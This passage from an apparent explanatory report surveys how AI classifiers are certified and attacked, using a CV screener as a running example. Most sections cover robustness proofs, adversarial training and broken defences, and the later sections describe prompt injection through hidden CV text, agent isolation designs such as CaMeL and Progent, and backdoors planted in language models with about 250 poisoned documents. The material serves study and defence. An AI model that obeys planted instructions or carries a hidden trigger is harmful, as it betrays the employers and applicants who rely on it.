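The problems closest to CV screening involve classifying sentences. One task is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The tools had to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

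Those proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. Some counterexamples may also be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A provider could probably get such a proof for the last stage of a screener, but not for the part that processes the language.

Verification tools can contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Vibecheck, in second place, gave none, although its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write it in two months. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

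Rounding is a more subtle problem. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so near a decision boundary the running network may behave differently from the one in the proof. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. The 2026 rules largely fixed the scoring, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

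### Networks that cannot change quickly

A developer can also design a network whose output changes slowly as its input changes, rather than analyse a finished one. If the network's Lipschitz constant is *K*, moving the input by a distance *d* moves the output by at most *K* × *d*. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when its score is positive, and the score is 0.8. If *K* is 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the decision, but if *K* is 20, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.04.

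The simplest way to bound *K* for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is 1,024, which makes the certificate practically useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the constant at 1 in every layer by using matrices that rotate or reflect the data without stretching them. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. They improve certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by up to 8% at an ℓ2 limit of 1.

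Checking a certificate takes almost no extra work, but the developer has to build the network this way from the start. Hu and colleagues also note that attention, the central mechanism of language models, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. A company that builds its screener on a bought language model can't use the method on that model.

### Certificates from noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It adds normally distributed random noise, with standard deviation σ (sigma), to every pixel value of an image and runs the classifier on the noisy copy. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common answer. This procedure acts as a new, "smoothed" classifier. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the provider has to sell that version.

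Let *pA* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer, and *pB* an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, R is therefore 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

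The formula works because an alteration only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues calculated the most votes the winner could lose, knowing only how the classifier voted before the shift. In the example, a shift of 1.0 could reduce the winner's share from 99% to about 63%, still a majority, but a shift of 1.2 could reduce it to about 47%. They also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

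For an image, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 30 brightness steps in each of 100 pixel values, or 9 steps in each of 1,000. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet picture, each can move by less than one step. The noise is much larger, at about 127 steps per value.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the provider has to estimate them from a sample. If all 100 noisy copies of an input get the same answer, the provider can be 99.9% confident that *pA* is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 0.75, which rises to 1.23 after 1,000 unanimous votes and 1.60 after 10,000. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a larger radius requires many more runs of the model for every decision.

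*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces this computation by almost a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images. Developers therefore train them on noisy examples or remove some of the noise first. The Laplace paper lists an earlier smoothing method that, with noisy training, has a certified accuracy of 69.8% at an ℓ1 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without noisy training, its certified accuracy is 10.2%, about as good as guessing.

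Certified accuracy depends on the images, the norm and the limit, so no single figure is the best. The competition's 2026 report includes networks that their developer calls state of the art for ℓ∞ limits. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Source | Images | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
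| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Some of these networks may be more robust than the table shows. For a wider network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the tool certified 60.3% of images but ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%.

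### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The certified networks are less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the network certified at 8/255 gets 57% of these images right, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90%. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which, beyond a certain point, a classifier can become more accurate only by becoming less robust. Each input has one strong clue that points to the correct class 95% of the time, and a small alteration can't reverse it. Each input also has many weak clues that together reveal the class almost perfectly, but a small alteration can reverse all of them at once. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better,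 it must rely on the weak clues, which makes it fragile. The paper proves that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task falls to at most 19% under attack, however much data it learns from.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10 the closest pair is about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while a common limit for attacks is 8/255, or about 0.03. Attacks within this limit therefore cannot make images from different classes identical, so some classifier must exist that is both accurate and robust on these images. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods.

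Both results can be correct, since one concerns an invented task and the other particular sets of photographs. But knowing that a good classifier exists isn't enough to find it from limited data. Recent progress supports Yang and colleagues to some extent. Hu and colleagues report better accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images than earlier certified methods, and their results were still improving as the networks grew. Robustness still reduces accuracy at present, but the size of that loss doesn't appear to be fixed.

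Robustness and accuracy may be harder to combine for CVs than for photographs. "Licensed electrician" and "unlicensed electrician" differ by one word, but an employer should treat them differently, so a screener that ignored every one-word change would be wrong about one of the two applicants. To justify weak robustness as necessary for accuracy, or low accuracy as necessary for robustness, a provider would need evidence from its own task.

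### Proofs against poisoned data

Certificates can also cover training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) considers an attacker who can add or remove a limited number of training examples. The defence divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding an example never moves the others.

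An added example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Adding *r* poisoned examples can therefore reduce the lead by at most 2*r*, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is greater than 2*r*. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models.

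In 2025 Anthropic and its British research partners needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in language models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer in a vote among models must lead by more than 500 votes, so the provider needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 90% vote for one answer and the rest for another, the lead is 80% of the total, and the provider needs at least 626.

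Suppose the maker of the CV screener has 100,000 past applications. Split among 626 models, that leaves about 160 for each to learn from. That may be enough for a simple scoring rule, but probably not for a model that has to learn from free text. Training hundreds of large language models, each on a tiny fraction of the usual data, isn't realistic.

In image classification, the strength of a guarantee against data poisoning depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Digits are so easy to tell apart that a model can learn them from a small part of the data.

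*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

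*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. But the guarantee assumes that the models share nothing an attacker could tamper with. If all 626 start from the same pre-trained language model, an attacker who tampers with it can influence every vote.

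The provider can, however, count suppliers instead of records. If it puts all records from one supplier into the same part, a dishonest supplier can affect only one model, no matter how many records it invents. A lead of three votes is then enough to withstand one bad supplier. This works only if the provider has many suppliers and none of them secretly controls several others.

Sometimes attackers can change only the labels, such as whether a past applicant turned out to be a good employee. For that case, Levine and Feizi train every model on all the unlabelled data and divide only the labels among the models, so each model has more data to learn from.

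Differential privacy is another way to prove limits on an attack's effect. Computer scientists developed it to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, by limiting how much any one record can influence a result. In training, this usually means capping each record's effect on the model and adding random noise. In the simplest version, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most eᵇ, where *b* is the "privacy budget". For *r* records, the factor is at most eʳᵇ.

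Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that rejects a particular good applicant. With a privacy budget of 1, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three to at most 20%. For five records the limit is 148%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit at 2.7% for 250 records would require a budget of 0.004, and the noise needed for that would probably ruin the model. Differential privacy therefore gives a useful guarantee against a handful of poisoned records, but hardly against hundreds. It also only limits the probability of an outcome before training, whereas partition aggregation can certify a particular prediction afterwards.

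Differential privacy can also help defend against altered inputs. The first guarantees for randomized smoothing came from its mathematics, applied to pixels instead of personal records. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply this mathematics to a model that removes noise from an image step by step, and report that this can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

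### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate always covers alterations only up to a certain size, a limit that Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not set. For example, a guarantee for three changed words would not apply to a CV with several paragraphs of hidden text.

The guarantees also depend on the type of change. *Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security, explains that smoothing gives guarantees for additive changes, in which the attacker adds something to each pixel value. Turning a picture slightly is a tiny change to a person, but it can alter almost every pixel value by a lot. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their colour values by half the brightness range has an ℓ2 size of about 43, far above the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example.

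Proofs can cover some physical changes, but so far only within very narrow limits. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves while pointed at an indoor object. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with a proof. The movements were on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Certificates for altered inputs can be valid even if the model has a backdoor. If the trigger is a bright square that changes the input by more than the certified limit, the model's output may be stable under every smaller change, but the attacker can still control it by adding the square. A provider would need a separate guarantee for the training data.

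A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. For example, a screener that rejects everybody is immune to every attack. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test data, where the developer knows the correct answers, but nobody has the correct answer for a new applicant's CV. Certified accuracy is also an average over the test set, so it may fall if applicants start to write differently.

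Finally, these proofs apply to the model, not to the system around it. If the screener's file reader drops half of a CV, the certificate covers only small changes to the remaining half.

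## Experiments with altered inputs

Certificates cover only narrowly defined changes, so most of what researchers know about robustness comes from attacking models and counting the mistakes. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might find mistakes that this one missed. If a model gets 70% of attacked images right, its provider knows only that its robust accuracy is 70% or less.

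### How an attack finds a harmful change

During training, a program calculates a number called the loss, which measures how wrong each of the network's answers is. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight increase in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight to lower the loss. An attacker can instead calculate the gradient for the pixels of an input image and adjust every pixel value to raise the loss, leaving the weights unchanged.

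An attacker can mislead a network by changing each pixel value only slightly, because the effects add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness step shifts the network's score by 0.001. Changing all of them by 8 steps in the harmful directions then shifts the score by almost 25. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.4.

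The simplest attack changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. It can get stuck, so careful testers run it from several random starting points.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training uses these attacks to produce training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim as a single objective:

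min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the alteration, S the set of alterations within the limit and L the loss. The attacker solves the "max" by finding the alteration that most increases the current network's loss, and the developer solves the "min" by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that alteration.

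A classifier with two inputs can illustrate one training step. Suppose it calculates the score *x*₁ + 10*x*₂ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. A photo of a cat has the values (1, 0.1), so the score is 2 and the answer is right. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2. Because both weights are positive, lowering both values by 0.2 does the most harm. The values become (0.8, −0.1) and the score falls to −0.2, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

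The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photo. With a common loss function (the logistic loss) and a step size of 1, the weights move from (1, 10) to about (1.44, 9.95). The altered photo now scores about 0.16, so the classifier labels it correctly again. An ordinary training step on the unaltered photo would have raised both weights, to about (1.12, 10.01), and the attack would still have worked. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the second value, which a small change can reverse.

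For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness levels. The program took seven attack steps on each image, then updated the weights once using the altered images and their correct labels. Each update therefore required eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Training on one-step attacks alone failed at this limit because the networks learned to resist those attacks but not stronger ones. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every input.

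Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well, but the search could still have missed a rare and much more harmful alteration.

### A record of broken defences

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and reduces ordinary accuracy, so many researchers looked for a less demanding defence. One was a detector, a component meant to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) cites that result and adds another attack on detectors. Detectors are vulnerable because an attacker who knows about one can search for a change that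 fools it and the classifier at once.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Its attacks broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set. These seven defences left the model's weakness in place and only made it harder to find, by distorting the gradient that attackers follow.

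Some of the seven cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Other defences changed the image at random, but an attacker can average the gradient over many random versions. Two defences did not rely on spoiled gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what they had reported. A variant of it kept 15% under a smaller limit on how much the attacker could change the image.

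An assessor can look for signs of spoiled gradients without inventing a new attack. According to Athalye and colleagues, results are suspicious if a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or if an attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and the robustness figure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

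After this, more developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the defence they target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, even though the developers had attempted such tests.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that a defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. The thirteen failures suggest that the tester should also want the defence to fail. Developers have little reason to spend weeks trying to break their own product. A single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists.

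The rule makes sense even for the CV screener. Although an applicant cannot see its weights and learns only whether an interview follows, applicants share what works, and someone who obtains the same software by posing as an employer can test thousands of files. A provider could reasonably report one figure for an attacker with full knowledge and another for an ordinary applicant, as long as it doesn't present the ordinary applicant's figure as the result for a fully informed attacker.

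### A standard attack

Because adaptive attacks take skilled people a long time, Croce and Hein built a standard attack, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four different attacks, with no settings for a developer to choose badly, and counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

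RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of model because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. It also invites adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model. Its maintainers point out that adaptive tests "cannot be standardized by definition".

The European Commission wants harmonised standards to use reproducible tests. A fixed attack is reproducible, but developers can learn to pass it, which makes such a standard awkward to write. Talluri cites a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A standard could perhaps fix the test conditions and let the testers choose the attack. It might specify what the testers know, how long they have and what they must record, and require that the provider did not choose the testers for their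 leniency.

AI may also make adaptive testing less laborious. In a 2025 study that Talluri cites, a language-model agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code. Models have become much better at long programming tasks since then. Providers could use them to attack their own systems more thoroughly, but others could also use them to attack those systems.

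### What training has achieved

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each test, next to the best ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
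|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four leading models date from 2024, and RobustBench listed nothing newer when Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, though better models may exist outside it. The best CIFAR-10 result at a limit of 8/255 is far above the 35.5% certified accuracy of another network at the same limit, but the certificate also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

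The last column makes adversarial training look worse than it is, because the best ordinary models often have a newer design or more training data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on unaltered images was then 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 for ImageNet. A provider can use this comparison to explain how much accuracy was lost in making a model robust, which research papers usually omit.

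A robust accuracy of 75% also offers less protection if the attacker can choose the input. If the attacker has ten images to choose from and the model's failures are independent, there is a 94% chance that the model can be made to misclassify at least one of them.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 rose steadily from 45.8% in 2017 to 66.6% in March 2021 and 75.3% in 2024. Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness grew with both but levelled off near 90%. No model on RobustBench comes close to 90% at the 8/255 limit, so that figure is presumably a projection. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the altered images fool people too.

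Reaching even that level could take a great deal of computing power. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites work suggesting that scaling up current adversarial training is highly inefficient, and describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved. Giving a model more computing time to reason about each input has helped language models, but it worked poorly against altered images unless the model had also had adversarial training.

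These results also depend on the type of change. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the testers counted only the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. A provider that trains a model against faint changes to every pixel can't assume it will withstand a rotation or a shift in colour.

### Road signs and stickers

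In most experiments, the researcher feeds the altered file straight into the model. An attacker in the street needs the change to still work when a camera captures it, and they don't control the camera's distance, angle or lighting. In 2017 Lu and colleagues photographed altered pictures from various distances and angles, and the network classified most of the photographs correctly. They concluded that the attacks of the time posed little danger to a moving car.

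In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers for a stop sign, using pictures of it under many conditions so that the effect would not depend on one viewpoint. The classifier misread the sign as they intended in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. Athalye and colleagues used a similar method against randomised defences, also looking for a change that works on average over many versions of the image.

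Attackers do not have to keep their changes faint. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that, when placed next to a banana, made a classifier report a toaster. People can see such a patch, but it withstands blur and distance better than a slight change to every pixel.

The stop-sign experiment tested only a classifier, using cropped pictures of the sign, rather than a complete car. A car may also use a map, other sensors and a long series of frames, any of which might correct the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the weakness can persist outside the laboratory, but not a reliable guide to how often it would cause an accident.

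Changing the medium can also remove an attack. White text on a white page disappears when somebody prints a CV and scans it. A screener could get the same effect by converting every file to an image and reading only the visible text. This would stop that one trick completely, but text recognition makes mistakes, and these would affect honest applicants.

### Noise, weather and other accidents

Article 15(4) of the AI Act concerns accidents such as fog, which call for a different experiment from the attacks in Article 15(5). The best-known test of accidental damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. RobustBench uses a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. The result is usually an average over all the kinds of damage, because none is chosen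 to do the most harm to a particular picture.

An average can still hide a serious fault. Suppose one model classifies 80% of pictures correctly for each of the 15 kinds of damage, while another classifies 85% correctly for 14 kinds but only 10% for the other, fog. Both average 80%, but the second would be unsuitable for a foggy coast. A provider needs the figure for each kind of damage and a rough estimate of how common each kind is where customers will use the system.

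Developers can also improve a model's test results by training it on similar alterations. Mintun and colleagues built a new set of damaged ImageNet pictures in 2021 and found that training on artificially altered images helped much less if the new damage looked different from the alterations in training. Later collections are more realistic. ImageNet-3DCC, for example, uses the estimated depth of a scene to make distant objects foggier than near ones. The fog is still simulated, so a provider of outdoor cameras would also want pictures of real fog.

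Measuring resistance to attack is a poor substitute for these tests. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. A provider that improved a system's score under AutoAttack could therefore make the system less robust in the sense of Article 15(4).

The maker of the CV screener could build its own collection of damaged files, with crooked scans, missing columns and garbled dates at several levels of severity. It should run them through the whole system, since much of the damage would occur in the file reader. This test takes little work compared with an adaptive attack, and a second team could repeat it exactly.

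### Defences for language models

People mostly attack language models by writing sentences. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as hidden text in a CV. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against such attacks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions.

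Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist repeated attempts. But a screener that reads thousands of CVs gives attackers that many chances to try.

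Some researchers therefore limit what the surrounding system lets the model do, instead of relying on the model to recognise malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, which works better than trying to spot malicious input. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

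Suppose the CV screener is an agent that can also send email, and a CV contains a hidden instruction to forward all the applications to a stranger. In CaMeL, a design from 2025, one model writes a complete plan from the employer's request without seeing any CV, so the hidden instruction can't add a step to the plan. A second model reads the CVs but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before acting on it. Progent, another design, checks every action against a list of rules, such as "send email only to applicants". A language model writes the rules and can update them during the task.

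Both designs block nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 24 against Progent. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29.9% of the ordinary tasks and Progent 60.8%. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller loss. In their tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* tested adapted versions of both systems and proposes a rival design, which may explain part of the difference.

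Open-ended tasks are harder for such designs. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the shop asks the agent to log in first. CaMeL let no attack through but completed no tasks with any of the four models reported in detail. Three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks without a defence and 7% to 25% with Progent. Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which puts designs that depend on such questions at a disadvantage, but an agent that fails most of its tasks would still be hard to sell.

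Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had more success in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner writes a long plan in advance, with branches for events such as a cookie notice. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A provider with a narrow product, such as a CV screener, might lose less performance because the product goes through much the same steps for every CV.

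There is little evidence on adaptive attacks. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, object that all existing benchmarks use fixed attacks, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive tests of web agents as still limited in scope. Xiang and colleagues consider the defence Progent vulnerable because the model that updates its rules reads text an attacker may have written. Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at that model, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Ordinary attacks had succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 26%.

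That result is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, tried one hand-written attack on one small model. They suspect that the harmless tone meant to deceive the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent with five models, and in nine of the ten comparisons could not distinguish the attack success rate from that of an undefended agent. These results may be due more to the simplifications than to the original designs. Only Meta SecAlign gave a measurable improvement. This ranking is the reverse of what one would expect from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks nearly always beat Meta SecAlign. A ranking based on fixed attacks therefore isn't a safe guide to which defence to buy.

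Some attacks remain possible even when isolation works perfectly. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make their agent follow a harmful branch of its own plan. The plan included a branch for cookie notices, and the model that looked at the screen mistook the fake notice for a real one. The researchers added checks by a second model and against the page's code, but found ways around those too.

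The CV screener has the same problem in a simpler form. Its score is supposed to depend on the CV, so no plan can separate the score from the CV. Isolation could stop hidden text from making the system send the applications to a stranger, but it could not stop that text from leading the model to credit the applicant with ten years of experience.

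## Experiments with poisoned training data

Poisoned training data can affect every application that the finished screener scores, unlike hidden text in one CV. To study this, researchers poison data, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on clean data.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share of the text used to train language models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In a simple theory, the damage grows with the square of the corrupted share, so doubling the share quadruples the damage. This is because training ends near the lowest point of the loss, where a small change to the model hardly raises it. In the experiments, the damage grew as a power of the share, but the exponent was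 not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A provider therefore has no fixed figure for how much bad data is harmless, but an ordinary accuracy test will reveal serious general damage.

Accuracy tests are much less effective at detecting poisoning that targets a single case. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on about 400 million captioned pictures after replacing 1,000 of them, or 0.00025%. The model then misclassified a picture chosen in advance in 60% of cases. One wrong answer barely affects average accuracy, so if someone poisoned a CV screener to reject one particular person, a test on 1,000 other CVs would not reveal the attack.

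A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests for a similar reason. If one CV in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test set of 10,000 CVs has a 99% chance of not containing it, and the model then behaves like a clean one throughout the test. The trigger can also be something common, such as the name of the college in the invented hiring records. The test set might include a few of that college's graduates, but the provider would notice the problem only if it compared results by college.

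### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, tested whether the percentage matters.

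The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on twice that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data for each combination, and trained every version three times.

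A poisoned document contained some genuine text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. The text was already noticeably damaged at a rise of 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the attack, likely because larger models also learn more from each example.

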